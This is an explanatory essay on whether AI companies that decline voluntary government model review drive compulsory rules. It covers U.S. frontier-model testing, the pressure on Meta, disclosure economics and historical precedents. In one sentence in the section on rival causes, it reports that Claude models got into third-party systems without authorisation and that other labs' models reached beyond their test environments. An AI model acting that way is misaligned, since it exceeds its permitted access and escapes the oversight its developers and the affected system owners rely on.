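# When AI companies decline voluntary model review: how voluntary schemes become compulsory

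## Voluntary review, mandatory disclosure and approval

In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its AI models to a voluntary government review. Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to one, according to a New York Times report relayed by Reuters in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*.

In a voluntary scheme, a government or industry body asks companies for something that no law obliges them to give, such as reports on their products or access to the products for testing. Governments often begin this way with a new technology, because officials may not yet know enough to write a law or may lack the votes to pass one. A scheme's participation is the share of the companies asked, or of the products covered, that it reaches. A company that stays outside after its competitors have joined is a holdout, as Meta was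 that June.

Some voluntary schemes stay voluntary for decades, while others give way to legal duties. The question of whether companies that decline to take part are to blame for that change arises in AI policy in Washington, the American states, London and Brussels, and in older schemes covering nanomaterials, food, medicines, nuclear power and finance.

### What happens in a pre-release review

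In a pre-release review, a government body tests an AI model before the public can use it. The models discussed here are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, does much of the testing under agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests by agreement and has no statutory powers.

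The developer first gives government evaluators access to an unreleased model. It often supplies a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and evaluators learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

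The evaluators then test the model with tasks. For cyber misuse, they might ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code to exploit it. For biological and chemical misuse, they test whether the model's answers would get an untrained person through steps that normally need a specialist. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from several agencies may take part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

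Developers also give up time. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary review framework. Under it, a developer can offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early, partly so that they can secure critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days. Trump pulled that draft in May, reportedly out of concern that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

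The order is narrower than a general safety review. It provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". It does not provide for biological or chemical tests, although CAISI's own agreements cover national-security risks in general.

The administration finished its framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public may not learn that a review took place. When the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration declined to produce key ones, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration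 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

This secrecy makes participation hard to measure. Meta's absence became public because four people talked to the New York Times, and OpenAI's submission of its Astra model became public because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. An absence is also not necessarily a refusal. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes an industry worry that firms the administration had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

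### Telling, being tested and waiting for permission

Suppose a company has designed a new battery for electric bicycles, and similar batteries have caught fire.

The company can send the safety agency a description of the product's chemistry, the results of its own fire tests and a list of known accidents. It can start selling whenever it likes, and the agency learns only what the company knows.

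The company can choose to have the battery tested. The agency's engineers overcharge, puncture and heat twenty samples, and they may find a fault that the company missed. But unless something else requires the company to act on the finding, it can ship the batteries right away.

Under an approval requirement, a company cannot sell its batteries until the agency agrees. This changes who is harmed when the agency is slow. If the company only has to notify the agency or submit to a test, delay leaves the public exposed to any danger from the batteries, whereas under an approval requirement it leaves the company with stock it cannot sell.

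### The steps from voluntary to compulsory

A government can ask for any of these things or require them. Arranged by legal force, the usual steps are these:

1. Voluntary reporting. Companies hand over information because someone asked.
2. Voluntary review. Companies submit the product itself for testing, as developers do with CAISI, and remain free to release it whatever the testers find.
3. A code that counts as evidence of obeying a law. The law sets a broad duty (batteries must not catch fire in ordinary use) and the code describes one accepted way of meeting it. A company may ignore the code, but then it has to show some other way that it meets the duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works along these lines.
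4. Mandatory disclosure. Companies have a legal duty to give information to a regulator or the public, with no need to wait for an answer.
5. An approval regime, also called licensing or preclearance. Companies have a legal duty to obtain permission before release.

Two bills in Congress illustrate the last two steps. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes the risks they test for and what they will do at given thresholds. They would also have to register with the Commerce Department and undergo an independent audit every year, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). These are mostly disclosure requirements, along with a duty for developers to do what their published frameworks promise.

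The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, is much closer to an approval requirement. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, for tests of cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under a strict licensing law, the developer would have to wait until the regulator acted.

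A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than requiring approval and ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

The steps rank schemes by legal force, which is a poor guide to how much a company hands over to officials. A developer that volunteers for testing may give them an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, while a disclosure law may require only documents. Governments can also skip steps or return to a lower one.

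### What can create a duty

In the United States, a legal duty on a developer can come from a statute passed by Congress or from a rule that an agency writes under authority a statute already gives it. The two are often combined. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would direct the Commerce Department to write the detailed regulations, and Trahan's would let a Commerce official issue rules raising the thresholds that determine which developers it covers.

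State legislatures can act too, and a state law can reach a company that does business in the state even if its offices are elsewhere. Congress can override state laws with a federal one. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups therefore asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum standard that states could add to.

An executive order is a weaker instrument. A president can use one to direct federal agencies, as Trump's June order did repeatedly, with deadlines of 30 and 60 days. But a president can impose a duty on private companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives him the power. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills because neither authorized it.

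President Biden's October 2023 order on AI was able to impose a reporting duty on some developers because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute. The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could pose serious security risks. Trump revoked the order early in his second term, since a president can revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress.

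Section 3(c) of Trump's order bars anyone from reading its frontier-model provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order does not specify what happens to a company that declines review, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. The firm also warned that standards from voluntary schemes can later become requirements in regulation or government contracts.

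Agencies also have powers from older laws. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* says that in mid-June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models on national-security grounds, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. The government used export controls to do this, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. This was the harshest federal measure of that month, even though Anthropic was already letting the government test its unreleased models. Meta, which had not agreed to share its models, received emails urging it to do so.

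### Two claims and their rivals

The claim that refusals lead to compulsion has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, refusals cause the mandate, so the law would not have come if the holdouts had joined. In the weak version, refusals add to pressure from other sources, so the law might have come anyway, perhaps later or in a milder form.

The strong claim is easier to test. Cases where a mandate followed nearly full participation count against it, as do cases where many companies refused and no mandate followed. The weak claim is compatible with almost any course of events, so it needs stronger evidence. The best evidence would be a statement by an official or legislator, made at the time, that cited non-participation as a reason for acting.

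An accident is the most obvious rival cause. In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into third-party systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition begins its case with that summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts, then complains that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. This complaint gives the weak claim some support, but it is about voluntary schemes in general, not any one company's refusal.

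Another jurisdiction's law can have the same effect. Companies that sell in a large market with a binding rule must already comply with it, so the same rule elsewhere costs them little extra. Legislators also borrow from each other, and similar definitions in two laws would be one sign of this.

Companies may also ask for rules themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Trump's order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September OpenAI asked Congress for national rules, including evaluation before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). By the end of November Amodei had outlined legislation of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

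This last rival explanation is hard to separate from refusal. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If he is right, the mere possibility that one company might back out is a reason for a law, even while every company is taking part.

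Full participation can also lead to law more directly. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Meta, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The signatories acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations. In December they agreed on deadlines, including the end of 2026 for an external auditor, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Legislators could copy these commitments into a bill.

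Politics can also shift for reasons that have little to do with any scheme. Democrats will take control of Congress in 2027. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren citing the personal conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a reason for new laws.

Cause can also run the other way, with the prospect of a law, or background threat, pushing companies to join a scheme to avoid something worse. If enough of them join, the political demand for a law may fade, which is called pre-emption by self-regulation. (Lawyers use "pre-emption" differently, for the displacement of state law by federal law.) High participation with no mandate therefore has at least two possible explanations. The companies' cooperation may have made a law unnecessary, or nobody was ever going to pass one.

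To tell these explanations apart, the same questions have to go to every case:

- Who asked which companies for what?
- How many took part?
- What did the regulator say about those that did not?
- What else was happening at the time: an accident, a foreign or state law, an industry request for rules, a change of government?
- What followed, and how long did it take?

The regulator's statements are most relevant to the weak claim, and the participation figures matter more for the strong one. How much weight to give either depends on the time between the scheme's failure and the mandate. If a mandate arrives a few months after a scheme fails, the failure is a plausible cause. After ten or fifteen years, too much else has usually happened for the sequence alone to be strong evidence of causation.

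## Why companies decline, and what the threat of a law does

When a company keeps its product from examiners, people may assume the worst. In 1981 two economists separately described conditions under which that suspicion alone would lead every seller to reveal what it knows, so governments would not need to require disclosure. AI model review meets few of those conditions, which explains much of why a company might decline.

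### The argument that silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may not lie but may reveal as little as he likes. If he leaves the box unlabelled, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged for three. By the same reasoning, they should read "at least six" as exactly six. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best to print the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist.

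With many sellers, the process happens in steps, and economists call it unravelling. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and firms can prove their quality for free. If no firm did so, buyers would pay 0.5, the average. Firms above 0.5 would then gain by proving their quality. Once they do, the average among the remaining firms falls to 0.25, so firms above 0.25 prove theirs too, and this continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by doing so.

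Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, treated the same problem as a game of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. His examples include a salesman facing a customer and a regulated firm facing a regulator. The decision-maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anyone who withholds information has something very unfavourable to hide. This result requires that communication cost nothing and that the decision-maker be able to detect when information is withheld.

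### Adding a cost

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied costly disclosure. Suppose disclosure costs c in the example above. A firm of quality q that discloses gets q − c. If every firm below a threshold t stays silent, each silent firm gets the average quality of the silent firms, t/2. The firm at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

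At a cost of 0.1, firms with products worth less than 0.2 stay silent and the top 80% disclose. At 0.25, only the top half disclose. At 0.5, nobody does, because even the best firm would keep only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after disclosing, the same price buyers pay when every firm is silent. So a cost equal to half the value of the best product prevents any unravelling. Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), derived a similar threshold for managers whose information would be useful to their competitors.

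Jovanovic did not think this gap justified a law. He concluded that markets already produce more disclosure than is socially optimal and that governments should, if anything, subsidise sale without disclosure. The example shows why. Spending on disclosure moves money from worse firms to better ones and produces nothing else. If no firm discloses, firms earn 0.5 on average. When disclosure is voluntary and costs 0.1, 80% of firms disclose and the average falls to 0.42. A law forcing every firm to disclose would lower it to 0.40.

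Jovanovic reached the same conclusion for information that has some wider social value, though he warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. His model also describes a market of sellers and buyers, whereas much of the danger from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought it, such as the users of software that someone attacks with its help. If a test leads a developer to fix a model, or gives defenders time to patch their systems, the money spent on it does more than transfer wealth between firms.

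### Why model review does not unravel

Silence unravels completely only if many other conditions hold. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of this literature by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists several, including that sellers know their own quality, buyers will pay for any improvement in it, buyers draw the right inference from silence, and everyone knows the range of quality on offer. Model review in the United States has trouble meeting most of these conditions, and the first problem is secrecy.

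The Trump administration's framework lets both the results and the list of participants stay secret, so a developer whose model did well cannot easily use the result to win customers, and a developer that stayed away may lose nothing. Developers can announce that they joined, as OpenAI did, but outsiders learn little from this about how the tests went. Grossman excluded from his argument claims that buyers cannot check, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.

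The government does see the results and knows which companies it asked, so it can be as sceptical of a company that declines as Milgrom's decision-maker would be. But it can't respond by paying less, as a buyer can when a seller stays silent. Officials can instead pressure the developer in private, refuse it contracts or look for an existing power to use against it. If none of that works, they can ask for a law.

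The costs of review are also large enough to matter. A developer may lose ground to rivals while it waits. Review also gives outsiders access to an unreleased product, and any leak of how the model works would help the competitors that Verrecchia had in mind. These costs are all part of c in the formula. For a company with a very safe model, c might still exceed the gain from proving that the model is safe, particularly since its customers may not care. Someone buying a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra for assurance that a stranger could not use the same model to design a pathogen.

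Developers may not know what their models can do until someone tests them, and this creates a problem for mandatory disclosure as well. Dranove and Jin describe work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell showing that when information is costly to acquire, a duty to disclose it may lead sellers to acquire less. For example, a drug company that had to reveal every finding about side effects might run fewer studies of them. A law that only made AI developers publish their own test results would carry the same risk. Giving government testers access would reduce that risk, since the government would run the tests itself.

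Companies also worry about what joining will lead to later:

- A firm with good results today may fear an obligation to disclose when its results are worse. A developer that submits one model will face questions if it does not submit the next.
- Disclosure can lower opinion of a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose long-term harms, even if its own brand was less harmful than others.
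- Information can supply the material for a stricter rule. In the United States, mandatory disclosure of the risk that cars would roll over, required by a law of 2000, helped bring about minimum performance standards for rollovers in 2005.
- Regulators may ask more of companies that have shown they can do more. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, modelled this and called self-regulation a double-edged sword, since it may head off legislation but leaves the greener firms facing higher demands if legislation comes anyway.

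All this makes a refusal hard to interpret, and a study of restaurants suggests that it would be hard even in a much simpler case. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced hygiene grades from A to D that restaurants could choose to have posted. Restaurants were inspected whether or not they posted, and posting cost little. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections led to a grade being posted online. Worse grades did go unposted more often, as the theory predicts, but among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones. The paper's preferred explanation is that the best restaurants stayed silent to signal that they had nothing to prove, while weaker As and better Bs posted to stand out from the rest. If both the best and the worst restaurants may stay silent, an official cannot tell much about a developer's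 model from the fact that the developer declined review.

### Adding the threat of a law

If customers will not punish companies for staying silent, a government can try to do so by warning them that a law may follow. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and polluters negotiating under this background threat. In the model, polluters agree to more pollution control when legislation is more likely, but an agreement is less likely when they can free-ride on other companies' efforts.

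Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argued that companies can pre-empt regulation by voluntarily doing just enough that consumers no longer find a political campaign worth the time and money it takes. They used American data on releases of toxic chemicals, with membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut releases when the threat increased. The proxy is open to question, since places with many conservationists may also have employees, customers and local newspapers that press companies directly.

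The effect of a threatened law on a company depends on how much the company's own choice changes the odds of that law. Suppose an industry has six firms, and joining a voluntary scheme costs each firm 2. A mandate would cost every firm a further 10, whether or not it had joined. The probability of a mandate is 0.6 if nobody joins and 0.1 if everyone does. If all six refuse, each faces an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If all six join, each faces 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. Every firm is better off if all six join than if all six refuse, but this doesn't guarantee that each firm will join.

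Suppose instead that each firm that joins lowers the probability of a law by the same amount, about 0.083. Joining costs a firm 2 and lowers its own expected cost from a law by only 0.83, so refusing is cheaper whatever the other five do. If the other five join, for example, a firm that refuses raises the probability only to about 0.18 and faces an expected cost of about 1.8, compared with 3 if it joins. Each firm that joins lowers the expected cost of a law across all six firms by about 5. But all six refuse, and each faces an expected cost of 6.

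Now suppose that legislators care only about whether every firm has joined, so a single refusal returns the probability of a law to 0.6. If all the others have joined, the last firm faces 3 if it joins and 6 if it refuses, so it joins. But universal refusal is also stable, because a firm that joins alone faces 8 (2 for joining and 6 from the threat of a law), compared with 6 if it refuses. Which outcome the industry reaches depends on what each firm expects the others to do.

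| How the threat responds | What the other five firms do | Expected cost of joining | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm moves it equally | All join | 3 | 1.8 |
| Each firm moves it equally | All refuse | 7.2 | 6 |
| One refusal restores it in full | All join | 3 | 6 |
| One refusal restores it in full | All refuse | 8 | 6 |
| Three joiners are enough to lower it | Two join | 3 | 6 |
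| Three joiners are enough to lower it | Three join | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows cover a case in between, where legislators are satisfied once half the industry has joined. Three firms then join, each knowing that the scheme would fail without it, and the other three are protected without joining. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied a version of this in which a regulator sets a pollution cap for a whole industry and taxes every firm if the industry misses it. They proved that a stable outcome with at least one participant always exists, so a scheme can survive free-riding. When several firms take part, though, each participant cuts its emissions until it is no better off than it would have been under the tax. The firms that stay out keep polluting untaxed, so they get the whole gain.

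That result holds only if firms can make up for one another. If ten factories each emit 10 tonnes and their combined cap is 50, six can meet it by cutting deeply while four do nothing. Testing does not work this way, because OpenAI cannot make a rival's unexamined model safer by having its own examined twice. A legislator who worries about the most dangerous model on the market therefore has good reason to care about the last holdout, which makes the third and fourth rows of the table more plausible for AI than for pollution.

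Which of the two claims about refusals is defensible also depends on how participation affects the probability of a mandate. If each firm's decision changes that probability equally, one refusal adds about eight percentage points, and at most the weak claim is defensible. If the probability depends only on whether every firm participates, one refusal adds fifty points, and the strong claim starts to look reasonable.

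None of these models can settle which is true, because the link between voluntary action and the chance of a law is an assumption in each of them. Experiments test the link more directly. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) presented voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials and recorded how much regulation each group then wanted. Fairly modest programmes reduced the demand for stricter rules in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This gives some support to the idea that the last holdout matters more than the others. However, the programmes were hypothetical, and people may respond differently when voting on a real bill after an accident, under pressure from lobbyists.

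Companies can also lobby to make a law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the probability of a law as the result of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In the six-firm example, a firm with 2 to spend would gain more by spending it on lobbying than on joining if lobbying lowered the probability by more than 0.083. Glachant nevertheless found that, in his model, an agreement that improves welfare always emerges and is more efficient than the pollution quota it replaces.

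Real companies differ from one another, unlike the six identical firms in the example. A developer that already does everything a mandate would require would lose little from one, and might gain if it burdened rivals, so it would not accept a loss of 2 to prevent it. This is one possible reason Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for mandatory testing in 2026, though a company that sincerely feared its competitors' models would ask for the same thing. By contrast, a company whose business depends on releasing models for anyone to download may expect to lose far more than 10 from a mandate.

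The threat of a law may also be empty. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, pointed out that governments often launch voluntary programmes without a strong regulatory threat, and suggested that regulators may fall back on such programmes when legislation has failed. In that case, companies can infer from the voluntary scheme that a law is unlikely, and refuse with little risk. Dranove and Jin cite an argument by the political scientist James Q. Wilson for why this might be common: the benefits of a disclosure law are spread thinly over millions of consumers, while its costs fall on a few sellers, who have strong reason to fight it. They also observe that public disasters have often led to such laws being passed. So after a scheme with poor participation, there may be no law for years and then one very quickly, for a reason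 that has little to do with participation.

### What voluntary schemes have achieved

Companies may join a scheme without changing what they do, and a government that sees this may conclude that it needs a law. The longest record comes from the chemical industry.

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice, in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic releases of members and non-members over roughly a decade. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox blamed the absence of explicit sanctions, which let firms take credit for membership without following the code.

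In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), meaning that companies would get no extra scrutiny for declining and no relief for joining. Its later Performance Track programme, by contrast, offered members less frequent reporting and faster permit reviews. In a 1999 study of chemical firms, Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon accounted for differences between firms that joined 33/50 and those that didn't, and found that participation led to a significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. They also found that firms joined partly in the hope of avoiding the costs of future mandatory rules.

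When Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna re-examined the programme in 2007, they found no evidence that participation had caused the decline in releases, which were already falling when the programme began. The EPA had also measured progress from 1988, three years before it invited anyone to join, so companies could count cuts they had already made. This disagreement is a reason for caution about judging any scheme by the trend among its members.

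Studies that separate the effect of voluntary commitments from that of a regulatory threat have tended to find that the threat has the larger effect. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a research summary on Boston College's website, describes a study in which the threat significantly affected emissions while commitments had little effect. In the 2018 review *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson notes that several scholars think voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong threat.

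In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. A threat may therefore bring reluctant members into a scheme, and they will need closer monitoring than the volunteers did.

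For AI, the most thorough scoring covers the voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

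The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average for it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible when eleven companies scored zero and none earned full marks.

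The pattern fits the economics of disclosure fairly well. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and both got the point for agreements that gave government testers direct access to their models. This was the part of the 2023 commitments closest to pre-release review, and no public evidence showed that the other 14 of the 16 signatories were doing it.

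A zero score means the researchers found no public evidence, so it may reflect discretion or inaction. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and companies have sensible reasons to keep their security arrangements private. Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group of companies that had signed nothing. They suspect the earliest signatories scored better because their business already matched the commitments, the same problem that divided researchers over 33/50. But the White House never set up a way to check, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies kept their word.

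### The case for leaving review voluntary

Defenders of voluntary review can accept most of this and still oppose a mandate. Their most interesting argument is that a mandate could make developers less candid. A developer that volunteers may hand over a model with its safeguards removed, answer awkward questions and mention problems it wasn't asked about. Under a legal duty, the same developer may have its lawyers work out the least it has to provide. Wang and colleagues, who criticise how the 2023 commitments worked, grant that voluntary measures let companies pursue goals other than minimising legal risk.

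American aviation provides the best-known evidence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

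NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports, which they probably would not have done if each report could end a career.

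The example is better evidence for confidentiality than for having no law. The law requires pilots to hold licences, airlines to hold certificates, and operators to report accidents to a separate federal board. Leniency matters to a pilot only because the FAA could otherwise impose a penalty. A legislature could copy the arrangement for AI by requiring developers to give testers access and barring punishment based on what the testers find. Pilots' reports also carry little of the risk that deters AI companies, because a pilot who admits to misreading an altitude reveals no trade secret and delays no product.

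Aviation reports also come only from people who choose to write them, so they can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. That is good enough when thousands of pilots fly the same approach and one of them reports the hazard. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, each with its own model, so candid reports from five of them provide no information about the sixth.

Defenders of voluntary schemes also point to speed. Trump's order of June 2026 produced a finished review framework in about two months, while the bills to require testing were still waiting for a vote in December. Officials can revise a voluntary framework as models change, whereas a statute may fix a definition that soon covers the wrong models. Drafters can address this by letting an agency adjust the details, as Representative Trahan's bill would. And a framework that rests on an executive order can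 end as quickly as Biden's reporting duty did.

The remaining argument is that nobody yet knows what the standard should be. Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as "empowering" a safety team or "protecting children", and concluded that such vague wording might not mean much. If a law used these phrases, courts would spend years interpreting them. Precise wording also has risks. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that may have encouraged doctors to avoid the sickest patients. In a model by Bar-Isaac and colleagues, firms that must disclose one aspect of quality invest in it and neglect the others. A law that measured only cyber capabilities could similarly lead companies to neglect work to prevent biological misuse.

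This is a good reason not to write a pass mark into law today, but a weaker reason not to require access. Government testers can examine a model before anyone has agreed what a safe result looks like, and they already do so with the companies that volunteer. A requirement would extend that to the companies that decline. In response, companies that now offer more than any law would ask for might become less open, and the studies of chemical plants and pilots give no good way to estimate how much.

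## United States: federal model review and the pressure on Meta

On 21 July 2023, almost three years before the Trump administration began pressing Meta to let the government test its AI models, the company promised to test them before release. It did so alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI, as part of the voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House that Wang and colleagues later scored. The commitments also included using independent experts for some of the testing and sharing information about risks with governments and each other. Eight more companies signed that September.

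### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023 Biden turned part of this into law through an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected both against theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

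Until Commerce wrote a more detailed definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At that rate, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

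This was mandatory disclosure, since no company had to hand over a model or wait for an answer. It had the weakness economists had found in disclosure duties. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run for certain dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

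Refusals don't explain this step, because all seven companies named in July had signed and eight more had joined them. When it announced the July commitments, the White House said it was already developing an executive order. The companies intended their commitments to last only until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Officials had planned the legal duty before they announced the voluntary scheme, so the gap of about 100 days between the two doesn't mean the scheme failed quickly.

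Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after a little under fifteen months. Three days later he signed his own order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Voluntary testing agreements outlasted the mandatory duty on companies. Biden's Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security". Its testers continued much the same work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

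### Who counted as a major developer

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not name the models. NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, prompt voluntary product improvements and keep the government informed about what AI can do.

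Tom's Hardware reported in May that every major American frontier lab was taking part. A month later, a New York Times report relayed by Reuters described Meta as the only major developer that was not. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April, before either report, so the reports differ on whether Meta counted as a major frontier developer. Participation in May was five out of five without Meta, or five out of six with it.

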